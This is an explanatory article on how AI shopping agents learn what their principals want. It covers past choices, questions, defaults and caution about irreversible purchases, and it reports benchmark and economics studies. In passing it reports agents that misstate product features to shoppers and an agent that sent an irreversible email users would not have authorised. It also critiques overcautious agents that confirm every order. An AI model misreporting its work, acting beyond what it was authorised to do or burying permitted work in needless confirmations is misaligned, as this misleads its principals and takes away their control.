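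The main results held when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but the models differed when a person's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If a principal supplies both choices and instructions, two shopping agents with identical records could resolve a contradiction between them differently.

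All of this evidence is about risk rather than shopping. A lottery has no brand, seller or labour conditions, and the screen lists everything that matters about it. The 13 pairs were also chosen to be informative, unlike the purchases in a person's history. Choices might have a larger advantage over words in shopping, since a product has more attributes to describe. But words could also be better than choices, because a person can easily say "Never buy from that shop again", while years of orders from other shops might never reveal that preference.

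### What else a prompt carries

Written instructions also vary for reasons unrelated to preference. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that then haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal in between left $4,000 for the two sides to split. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

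Everyone wanted to capture as much of the $4,000 as possible, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. Yet the deals varied at least as much as when people haggled in person. The prompt writers' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. A numerical encoding of the prompts' text explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the underlying skill "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own objective. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that the result suggests prompts carry differences between the people who write them.

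An agent inferring preferences may be unable to tell whether a curt message about coffee comes from someone who doesn't care which bag arrives or from someone who cares a great deal but writes badly. If the agent treats them alike, the second person gets worse purchases because they write less fluently. Past orders offer some protection, because choosing a bag of coffee takes no skill at writing prompts.

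### When there are many things to care about

Any profile an agent builds will contain errors, and *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) shows that these errors do more damage as the number of relevant attributes grows. In Liang's main example, dating, each person is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, and their best match is the person closest to them. An AI platform makes a noisy copy of each person by adding a random error to each attribute, then pairs people whose copies are closest. The alternative is to meet a few people in person, judge their closeness without error, and pick the closest.

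The theorem is that with enough attributes, meeting two people in person gives a better expected match than searching any number of copies. The table gives an example in which the typical error on each attribute is 0.25 and all candidates lie within a distance of 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Attributes | Expected distance to a random person | Better of two met in person | Endless search of noisy copies |
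|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.643 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.842 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.929 | 0.932 |

The noisy search wins easily when only one attribute matters but narrowly loses when 20 do. Each attribute adds its own error, so with many attributes, the copy that looks closest does so mostly because of lucky errors. A top-rated product with few reviews owes its position to luck in much the same way.

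The theorem is weaker than it sounds. At 20 attributes both methods do only slightly better than a random pick, so the result is better evidence that a noisy search is futile than that two meetings are valuable. It also depends on how the errors grow. In Liang's model, each attribute contributes less to the distance between people as more are added, but the error on each stays the same. If the errors shrank at the same rate, a big enough search using accurate copies would win again.

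Liang gives home buying as another application, with house visits in place of meetings. The comparison seems fair, since people often know that a house feels right without being able to say why. Coffee is a much easier case because it has few attributes, and the agent can read some of them, such as price, without error. So the theorem is a reason to let an agent buy coffee on its own but have it shortlist houses for the family to visit.

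In an extension of the model, the platform has better data on some people than on others who are otherwise identical. It matches users with the better-documented group more than half the time, and almost always when there are many attributes. If the same holds for products, an agent with a detailed profile of its principal will still favor those with the fullest listings.

### Clues from the surroundings

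An agent can learn from past choices that nobody recorded, because those choices leave traces in the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that Alice sends to a door, forgetting to mention the vase in the way. Because Alice has been living in the room and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

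The calculation resembles the coffee update, except that the evidence is a single snapshot. For each possible set of preferences, the algorithm works out all the ways Alice might have behaved and how likely each is to have produced the current state of the room. It assumes, as a logit model does, that she nearly always takes the best action when the stakes are large and acts almost at random when they are small. It then gives more weight to preferences that make the snapshot likely. In simple simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase in one test and, in another, saw apples in a basket and began to harvest more without instruction.

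*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats such snapshots as one of many kinds of human behaviour that an agent can interpret as a choice. For example, if a carpet is pristine, people have probably been walking around it on purpose. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method from small grids to simulated robots, which could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it well.

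A purchasing agent might learn about its principal's surroundings from a photo of the kitchen, a calendar or a list of what the principal owns. A coffee grinder on the counter suggests buying whole beans, and three unopened bags in the cupboard suggest not buying coffee at all. Such evidence can prevent mistakes that a profile of tastes would not, such as when an agent in Anthropic's *Project Deal* bought a snowboard that its principal already had.

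Two of the failures that Shah and colleagues report would also occur in shopping. In one simulation, a battery was missing and a toy train was running. The algorithm concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries, because the snapshot could hardly distinguish the two. An agent could similarly mistake what a principal puts up with for what they want. In the other simulation, the robot gave the vase almost no weight and walked through it. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence of her preferences. Similarly, if the coffee buyer has never seen a fair-trade certified bag on sale, their past purchases don't show whether they care about certification, and an agent could wrongly give it almost no weight.

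### Orders that mislead

The coffee update assumed that one person with stable values made all six choices, for themselves, in circumstances like today's. Each part of that assumption fails in real accounts.

A gift reflects what the buyer thinks someone else would like. Suppose the principal once bought a $40 luxury bag as a gift instead of the usual one at $19. Under the logit model above, that order is about 1,490 times as likely from someone who values the luxury at $21 as from someone who values it at $5, so one birthday present would outweigh years of ordinary orders. If the model instead allows a 5% chance that any order is a gift, and assumes that gift buyers choose the luxury bag half the time, the ratio falls to about 20, which is still large but which a few ordinary orders can correct. The same allowance should cover one-off needs, such as decaf for a visiting parent.

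Shared accounts are harder to learn from because the misleading orders recur regularly. If a flatmate places every third order, the agent may blend both people's preferences into a profile that suits neither. Delivery names, payment cards and order times can help the agent tell their orders apart.

Past choices can also mislead an agent if the principal was poorer when they made them. An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who has more money, so they are willing to pay more for the same improvement. A student who would never pay $2 extra for better coffee may happily pay $6 extra after a few years in a job, even if they enjoy it just as much as before. An agent that learned from the student's orders would keep buying the cheaper coffee, and if the principal no longer checks its purchases, it will have no new choices to correct it.

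People also change their minds. The usual remedy is to give older orders less weight, for example by counting one from two years ago as half an order. This helps with poverty too, but it discards good evidence about people who haven't changed. A sudden break in the pattern is probably a better signal than an order's age. If someone who has bought beef every week stops for two months, the agent should doubt everything it had inferred about their meals.

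### What a fuller profile reveals to sellers

A better profile helps the agent make better purchases, but it may also lead to higher prices if sellers learn what it contains. If the roaster learned that v is $8.80, it could raise the price of Option B from $19 to almost $22.80 before this principal would do better with A, earning almost $3.80 more per order.

An agent can reveal the most its customer would pay without mentioning money. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one AI agent shopped for headphones by talking to another that played the seller, with five products priced from $50 to $400. Some buyers' agents received a description of their customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no dollar figure. Others received only a maximum budget, with strict orders to keep it secret. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated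 the most the customer would pay. The researchers ran 720 conversations, with target figures from $50 to $500.

When the target rose by $100, the estimates rose by $100 on average for agents with a description, but by only $21 for agents with a secret budget. The agents with a description revealed the target through how they shopped. The student's agent deliberated over whether a $40 upgrade was worth it, while the audiophile's asked about lossless sound and did not hesitate at the top price. Removing every mention of the customer's job, possessions and finances from the transcripts reduced the average rise only to $93. An instruction to protect the customer's privacy would probably not help much either, because the agent's shopping behaviour reveals the target even when the agent discloses nothing it was told to hide.

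These numbers may overstate the leak in practice. The customers were fictional, and the researchers decided what each would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the agent making the estimates may have recognised its own stereotypes of students and audiophiles. Real people fit them less neatly. The seller was also told to be honest and could not charge more, so the study measured what a seller could learn but not what customers would lose.

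Alavi and Nozari suggest three untested defences. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request before the seller's side sees it, the agent could present a different persona each time, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to one person. Each defence gives up some personalisation. A generic request for 1 kg of coffee would hide the $3.80, but it would also keep the seller from tailoring suggestions to this buyer. Where shops post the same price for everyone, the agent could more simply compare the listings itself and not discuss its principal at all.

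## Asking the principal: which questions, and how many

Past orders can't show what a principal thinks of a label they have never seen. The agent can ask the principal, and unlike talking to a seller, this reveals nothing to the people who set the prices. But each question takes some of the time the principal hoped to save by delegating, so the agent needs some idea of what an answer is worth.

### What an answer is worth

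Suppose the agent knows everything about the coffee buyer except how much they value fair-trade certification. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the figure is $2 and a 30% chance that it is $7. The table gives the net value of each course of action.

| | Certification worth $2 (70%) | Certification worth $7 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B | $17.80 | $17.80 | $17.80 |
| Buy C | $13.80 | $18.80 | $15.30 |
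| Ask, then buy the better one | $17.80 | $18.80 | $18.10 |

If the agent can't ask, it should buy B. An answer raises the average from $17.80 to $18.10, so it is worth $0.30. The same figure comes from multiplying the 30% chance that the answer changes the purchase by the $1 that the change would gain. Decision theorists call this the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to papers from 1956 and 1966. In general,

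value of a question = average net value of the best purchase after each answer − net value of the best purchase now

Asking also takes the principal's time, so a question is worthwhile only if its answer is worth more than that time. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour would give up 54 seconds for an answer worth $0.30. A ten-second question is therefore worth asking, but one that sends them off to read about certification schemes for five minutes is not. For an office buying 100 kg, the answer would be worth a hundred times as much, $30, or an hour and a half of that person's time. If the principal places the smaller order every month and their view doesn't change, one answer is worth $3.60 over a year.

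An answer that can't change the purchase is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. Suppose certification is equally likely to be worth $0 or $5 to the buyer. The agent is more uncertain than before (1 bit of entropy compared with 0.88), but B is the best purchase either way. An agent that always asks the question that most reduces its uncertainty would choose this one over the one worth 30 cents.

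Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the rule into agents that run on language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, simulates the answers to several candidate questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its choice. For one test, in a simulated online store called WebShop, they cut requests such as "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" down to "buy a t-shirt". Across all tests, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did badly when each question carried a very large penalty. At the highest penalty in one guessing game, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The calculation depends on the model's probabilities, which were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

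Without such a rule, agents are poor at telling which facts matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models planning jobs, such as routing vehicles, and withheld some facts. Many of the facts that would change the best plan were paired with one that sounded just as important but would change nothing. For example, it might matter that one van had to be back by 10:00 but not that another had to be back by 10:40. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones paired with them. A shopping agent makes the same mistake if it asks how soon the coffee must arrive when all three bags would come on Tuesday. It can avoid this by checking what is available before it asks anything.

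### Acting first and taking corrections

Sometimes the principal spends less effort if the agent proposes a purchase and lets them object. Suppose answering a question takes the coffee buyer 10 cents' worth of effort and correcting a proposal takes 20 cents' worth. If the agent proposes B, the buyer has to correct it only 30% of the time, so the effort averages 6 cents, compared with 10 cents for answering a question.

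In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) extended the rule to compare these two courses. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, the agent often calculated that asking a question would add nothing. In a separate test on household tasks, where it had to ask beforehand or not at all, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked less as they reasoned more, so a principal can't count on an agent that reasons more to check more often.

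Corrections work less well when people explain them badly. When Tang and colleagues had people respond to a wrong plan, 43% of the replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's. A coffee buyer who answers "no, not that one" has ruled out B but hasn't said whether they want the label or the cheaper bag. They also can't ask for C unless they know it exists.

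### Five ways to find out what someone wants

An agent can use the value of information to decide whether to ask, but it also has to choose the form of the question. The main methods differ in what they require of the principal and what they assume.

| Method | What the coffee buyer does | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conjoint analysis | Chooses repeatedly between invented bags that differ in several ways at once | The list of attributes is complete and their values add up |
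| Minimax-regret elicitation | Answers questions that narrow the range of possible values | Every answer is true |
| Bayesian question selection | Compares the pair of options that should teach the agent most | The agent starts with sensible probabilities and knows how often people answer inconsistently |
| Reactions to examples | Says what they like and dislike about particular bags | People recognise what they want when they see it |
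| Free-form questioning | Answers everyday questions from a language model | People can describe what they want and the model understands them |

Market researchers have used conjoint analysis since the 1970s. It infers from people's choices how much weight they give each attribute, using the same kind of statistics that Kireyev applied to hotel bookings, so nobody has to name a price. It also requires many choices. A company can justify collecting them to learn about thousands of customers, but few people would compare a dozen invented coffees to improve one order.

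Minimax-regret elicitation doesn't require probabilities for the principal's possible preferences. The agent works out the most the principal could lose by choosing each option, compared with the best alternative. It then picks the option with the smallest such loss and asks questions to reduce that loss. *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) presents ways to do this with as few questions as possible.

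Suppose the agent knows only that certification is worth between $0 and $9 to the coffee buyer. The worst-case loss, or maximum regret, is $6.80 for A, $3.00 for B and $6.00 for C. The agent would therefore buy B, or first ask whether the buyer prefers B at $19 or C at $22. C is the better purchase only if certification is worth more than $6, so either answer reduces the worst-case loss to zero.

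But the method would recommend that question even if only one person in a thousand valued certification so highly. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) accepts minimax regret as reasonable when an agent has no information about which values are likely, and warns that the agent must also consider the burden of its questions. The answer may also no longer be enough to settle the choice if prices change. A buyer who picks B has shown that certification is worth less than $6 to them. If C drops to $20 next month, it becomes the better purchase for anyone who values certification above $4, and the worst-case loss from buying B returns to $2. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that for transplant policies, too, a guarantee for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another.

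A Bayesian method handles mistakes better than minimax regret. If the coffee buyer taps the wrong bag, a minimax-regret agent permanently rules out the buyer's true value, while a Bayesian agent only lowers its probability, which later answers can raise again. *Preference Construction* (2025) relies on this to tolerate contradictory comparisons from the same person.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combined this approach with everyday language to predict which news articles people would want to read. A language model listed ten features that might matter, such as whether an article was about science. A statistical program then chose the comparison expected to reduce its uncertainty most. The language model put that comparison into words and wrote an example article for each side. With about 40 people in each version of the study, the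 program's questions led to better predictions than comparisons the language model generated on its own. An agent that worked this way would still miss any preference outside its ten features, and the question that reduces uncertainty most isn't always the one that most improves the purchase.

Free-form questions can uncover preferences that nobody put on a list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested an approach they called GATE, in which GPT-4, then a leading model, interviewed people for five minutes and predicted their later judgements. The 388 participants judged which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The interviews led to better predictions than people's written instructions in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found them no more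 tiring than writing instructions. The written instructions sometimes contradicted people's later judgements. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu".

### Why some preferences need more than a question

All these methods work poorly when the principal has no answer yet. A coffee buyer can say at once whether they want 1 kg or 2 kg. But they may have to taste a light roast, or at least compare it with something familiar, to know whether they like it. They also may not know what a label is worth to them until someone explains what it guarantees.

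These examples match a distinction made in the economics of information in the 1970s. Buyers can judge a search quality before they buy, but an experience quality only by using the product. They can't easily judge a credence quality even after using the product, so they have to trust someone. Saracay and colleagues at Stanford adapted the distinction to describe how people form preferences. In their version, a question is enough for a search feature, but an experience feature calls for examples and a credence feature calls for an explanation.

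The Stanford team built these categories into CoPref, a model of shoppers. A simulated shopper starts with views on only a few features, and forms a view on another when the agent brings it up in a suitable way. For example, a shopper who first needs an explanation of fabrics won't form a view on fabric if the agent only asks about it.

To test the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. Participants then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature for which everyone chose the same option, so an agent can't rely on a fixed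 list of features that need explaining.

This is decent evidence that people differ in what they can answer, but weaker evidence that the help worked. The study counted any preference a participant typed in, and someone who has just read a short explanation of lyocell may type one only because they feel they ought to have an opinion.

### What happens when agents shop with unsure customers

CoShop, the test that Saracay and colleagues built on this model, pairs an agent with a simulated shopper looking for clothes, films or books. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a view on. The pair succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real person had bought or rated highly.

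Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. None of the five models got above 56% in any of the three categories when learning preferences in conversation. GPT-5.2 reached 56% for clothes but only 6% for books.

Part of the drop comes from having to ask questions at all. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

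Saracay and colleagues found that the agents failed in two ways. Some left out or misstated features of the products they recommended in their reports. The larger problem for most models was that shoppers had learned too little about their own preferences to recognise the right item. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. No model got shoppers to form views on more than 54% of the relevant features. All five models asked questions and showed products, but they hardly ever explained a technical feature. GPT-5.2 also used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already made clear.

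When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 Mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. When the model had access to the shopper's past ratings, the rate fell to 24%. This suggests that an agent with a long purchase history may still need to talk to the shopper.

The headline figure probably exaggerates how badly these agents would serve real people. The test counts only one item as right, whereas most people looking for a sweater would be happy with several. The simulation also sorted each shopper's features by comparing the shopper's past purchases with the catalogue. Oddly, this meant that every clothes shopper needed to see an example before they could want something waterproof, and every reader needed an explanation before they could want a particular author. In other ways the test was too easy, since shoppers formed a view after a single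 mention and never changed it.

### Preferences that appear or change along the way

Real shoppers change their minds, often because of what the agent shows them. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four kinds of preference, with 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. Some preferences are firm but unmentioned, such as a shoe size, and some are flexible. Others are impossible to satisfy, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the agent has to find out what the person would accept instead. Finally, triggered preferences don't exist until the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may decide they want them after seeing a shoe that has them.

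Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, satisfied every preference in only 26% to 29% of shopping scenarios and 19% to 21% of travel scenarios. Its average scores for each kind of preference, where 1 means full satisfaction, show where it lost points.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
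| Impossible to satisfy | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Across all the models, triggered preferences scored between 0.09 and 0.30 in shopping. In travel, with the standard prompt, three of the five models did worse on preferences that were impossible to satisfy than on triggered ones, so the results don't support the study's claim that triggered preferences are the hardest kind everywhere.

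The shopping scores also deserve some caution, because the 100 scenarios contained only about 35 triggered preferences, and some of those were strange. For example, a person buying protein powder wants a tub with exactly 19 servings but says so only if the agent mentions that number, a preference that a human shop assistant would probably miss too.

Telling the models before each step to consider what they didn't know made little difference to the stronger ones and made the weakest perform worse. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%.

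In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) simulated users who had limited patience and who might want something different after being asked a question, without saying so. In WebShop, agents that never asked succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best questioning method. The gain was much larger in retail customer service, where the best method raised success from 49.9% to 71.6%. A misunderstanding matters more there because the agent is changing real orders, whereas in WebShop it can often guess acceptably.

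### How many questions people will put up with

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose when they can ask only a few questions. They tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks and calculated the attention burden of the questions each model asked. This burden rose with the number of questions and was higher for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking.

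| Most questions allowed | Saving in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

A single question gave about half the benefit of unlimited asking, and each further question added less. Agents limited to one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but this overstates the value of those questions because agents that never asked already earned most of that score.

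Two annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions and usually found the one whose questions were less useful more tiring. The length of the questions made little difference. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and someone interrupted at work might mind the length more.

In WebShop, the simulated customers each held back about seven requirements, and shopping agents uncovered only 31.1% of them even with no limit on questions. Letting an agent ask more questions won't help much if it asks bad ones.

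The right number of questions depends on how well the agent asks them. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. The CoShop and ACCORD results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what a current agent can find out.

### Questions that change the answer

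An agent can ask about the right thing and still get a misleading answer. People may say yes to "Would you like your coffee to support farmers?" because it reflects well on them. Suppose everyone who values certification at $7 says they care about it a lot, and so do 20% of those who value it at $2. An agent that buys C for everyone who says so gains $1 on 30% of orders but loses $4 on another 14%. On average, that is 26 cents per order worse than buying B without asking. In this example, the question becomes useless to an agent that believes every answer once about one in nine of the people who value certification at $2 exaggerate.

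A better question puts the cost next to the benefit: "The certified coffee is $3 more than your usual one and comes from a different roaster. Which should I order?" The buyer now has to give something up to look generous. This wording can still steer people, for example by calling one coffee "your usual". If the agent asks for a dollar figure instead, any number it suggests may pull the answer towards it.

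Examples can create the preference they are supposed to reveal. If an agent shows a coffee buyer four light roasts, the buyer may think the only decision is which light roast to buy. A shop's agent also has a reason to choose examples with high margins. CoPref can't detect this influence because, unlike a real person, each simulated shopper has a known, fixed set of true preferences that the agent can help uncover but not change.

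The evidence that questioning shifts people's preferences is limited. Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who only wrote instructions, and found no difference. But they compared groups, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out, and GPT-4 was not being used to sell anything.

An agent can reduce the risk by showing the principal's usual product alongside examples that differ from it in both directions. It can also treat a new preference as provisional. If the principal picks the certified coffee after an explanation but goes back to the roaster when the agent offers both bags the next month, the agent should give the second choice more weight.

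## Defaults, and when to hold back from buying

Even after asking a good question or two, a purchasing agent will still be unsure about some of what its principal wants. It can then use a default, show the principal a shortlist, or buy nothing. There are several kinds of default, and they can lead to different purchases.

### What each rule would buy

One default is to buy what the average buyer wants, which could mean either the most popular option or the one with the highest average value to buyers. Suppose 55% of coffee buyers care only about price and safe delivery, while 45% would also pay $10 more for the better rating. Option A is then the most popular bag, but Option B has the higher average net value, $15.30 compared with $14.00. This is because buyers who value the rating lose $6.80 if they get A, while the others lose only $3.20 if they get B. Buying A for everyone gives more people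 the bag they prefer, but the total loss to the rest is larger than if everyone got B.

The agent could instead copy similar buyers. If the principal buys organic vegetables, and most people who buy them choose certified coffee, the agent buys Option C. Or it could repeat the principal's last choice, Option B.

The fourth default is to minimise the worst-case regret, which requires only a range for each value. Suppose the better rating is worth up to $8 to the principal, the familiar roaster up to $6 and the certification up to $9. The most the principal could lose compared with the best choice is $10.80 with A, $6.00 with B and $9.00 with C, so the agent buys B. But the result depends on the ranges. If the certification could be worth up to $13, the agent would buy C.

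The table shows the results for the original principal, whose time is worth $20 an hour, assuming that choosing from a shortlist takes 30 seconds and shopping alone takes ten minutes.

| Rule | Coffee | Net value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular choice | A | $14.00 |
| Highest average value | B | $17.80 |
| Similar buyers' choice | C | $13.80 |
| Same as last time | B | $17.80 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | B | $17.80 |
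| Shortlist | B, chosen by the principal | $17.63 |
| No purchase | B, bought by the principal | $14.47 |

Three of the defaults select B at today's prices. If the roaster raised its price to $25, repeating the last order would still select B, but choosing the highest average value would select A, and the regret rule would select C. The principal would then be best off with A.

Buying nothing is a better choice here than two of the three bags, even though the principal would rather have any of them than no coffee. This is because the principal knows what they like and can shop for themselves. Someone who has never bought coffee before would gain less from getting the decision back.

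### How firmly defaults hold people

A default matters more if people rarely overturn it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-in choice, where people had to act to get something, with an opt-out choice, where they had to act to avoid it. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, which came to about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

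The effect varied widely. Ten of the 58 results were not statistically significant, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. They also worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily take an agent's suggestion of "your usual coffee" as both.

Even so, Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, found in a randomised trial in Germany that making the greener, more expensive electricity contract the default raised purchases nearly tenfold. The trial covered nearly 42,000 households, and the green contract cost about $21 more a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. In a Swiss study of more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses, quoted in Then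 Do Better's *Consumer green energy default choice is sticky*, around 80% stayed with a green default, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

People do overturn defaults that cost them a lot. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues) studied a pension plan that took 12% of new employees' income unless they objected. A year after joining, only 25% remained at that rate. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues) found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by just 0.6% of income, partly because people change jobs and withdraw their savings. So an agent's default probably matters most for small purchases, which principals have little reason to check.

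Publication bias may exaggerate these effects, since studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. Later work is less reassuring about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a review of more than 200 publications, and their correction cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether the average was above zero.

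Critics of the correction object to the average. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that the same model implies large differences between nudges, with an average effect of 0.26 among those that work in the intended direction. The near-zero figure depends on assuming that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results. The corrected average across all interventions was zero. The small group of nudges kept about half its original effect, but the statistical support for this was weak.

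The German trial was large and randomised, and none of this undermines it. The corrections are a good reason not to expect a 27-point effect from every default, but they don't show that defaults are unimportant.

### Whether silence counts as consent

Suppose 30% of coffee buyers would choose the certified bag from a neutral list, but 57% accept it when an agent has already put it in the cart. Nearly half of those acceptances (27 out of 57) come from the default. An agent that treats every approval as a preference for certification will be wrong about everyone who accepted because of the default.

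The German trial shows how little a household's failure to object to a default can reveal about its politics. When households had to opt in to green electricity, those in areas with more support for the Green party were more likely to buy it. When green electricity was the default, that link disappeared. Follow-up experiments suggested that the default's effect didn't come from people failing to notice it, so many of them had at least gone along with it knowingly.

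A principal who never sees a default can't agree to it, because they don't know there was a choice. Drinking the coffee the agent bought doesn't change this. At most, they have agreed to let the agent use its judgement, which permits it to buy something reasonable but isn't evidence that they wanted this particular bag.

Principals can consent to a rule in advance. A principal who has told the agent "if I don't say, get what I had last time" has agreed to repeat purchases without seeing each order. The rule has to be specific enough for the principal to predict roughly what the agent will buy, so "use your best judgement" doesn't qualify.

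An agent can also mistake its own unseen defaults for the principal's preferences. If it buys a product once by default and the principal doesn't complain, that product becomes "what this buyer chose last time". By the sixth order, the purchase history looks like a loyal customer's, even though the principal has never made a choice. The agent should record who made each decision and give its own decisions much less weight when inferring what the principal wants.

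### Caution where mistakes are hard to undo

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants should be more careful about purchases that are hard to reverse. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the principal will reject a $40 kettle. If returning it takes $5 worth of effort, the expected loss is 10 cents. If the sale is final, the expected loss is 80 cents. Asking the principal to confirm takes a minute of their time, worth 33 cents, so the agent should buy the returnable kettle without asking but ask before buying the other. It should also be willing to pay up to 23 cents more for the right to return the kettle, because that is the difference between the 33 cents of the principal's time and the expected loss of 10 cents.

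People seem to want agents to ask before doing something that can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They were happy to let it find files and plan schedules. When it sent an email to a professor, which it could not take back, their trust fell to 3.10 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask first rose to 4.65. Some regretted letting the agent act even when they rated the result a success, because it had done something they would not have authorised. The researchers call this delegation regret.

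The sample was small, and none of the tasks involved shopping. The study also can't fully separate irreversibility from high stakes. In its highest-stakes task, the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, and a student could still verify the answer before acting on it. But an order resembles the email in the ways that mattered, since it commits the principal to something and goes to somebody else.

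A spending cap limits what the principal can lose in the worst case. But a cap on each order doesn't stop an agent from ordering twice, so the principal also needs a monthly limit.

A third safeguard is for the agent to confirm with the principal any purchase that departs from habit, such as one from a new seller or at a price more than 20% above the last. For the coffee buyer, the agent would buy B at $19 without asking, but would ask before buying A or C. The price limit is $22.80, which happens to be exactly the price at which A becomes as good as B for this principal. The agent couldn't have known that, and for another buyer the right limit might be 5% or 50%.

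This rule favours whichever seller the buyer used first. Suppose an equally good coffee appears at $16, and the buyer has no special loyalty to the usual roaster. An agent that never departs from habit without permission, and never asks for it, costs that buyer $3 an order. The agent can avoid this by placing the usual order and mentioning the cheaper coffee for next time. The rule also doesn't help with a first purchase, when the agent has no habit to follow and usually knows least.

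Holding back can also be risky. While an agent waits for an answer, a concert may sell out or a prescription may run out over a long weekend, and the agent can't undo the delay. It should therefore compare the harm from a wrong purchase with the harm from making none.

### What too much caution costs

An agent that asks the principal to confirm every order gives back much of the work they delegated. If it places 200 orders a year and each confirmation takes a minute, the principal spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on approvals, worth about $67. If 5% of the orders would have been mistakes costing $3.80 each, catching all of them saves only $38.

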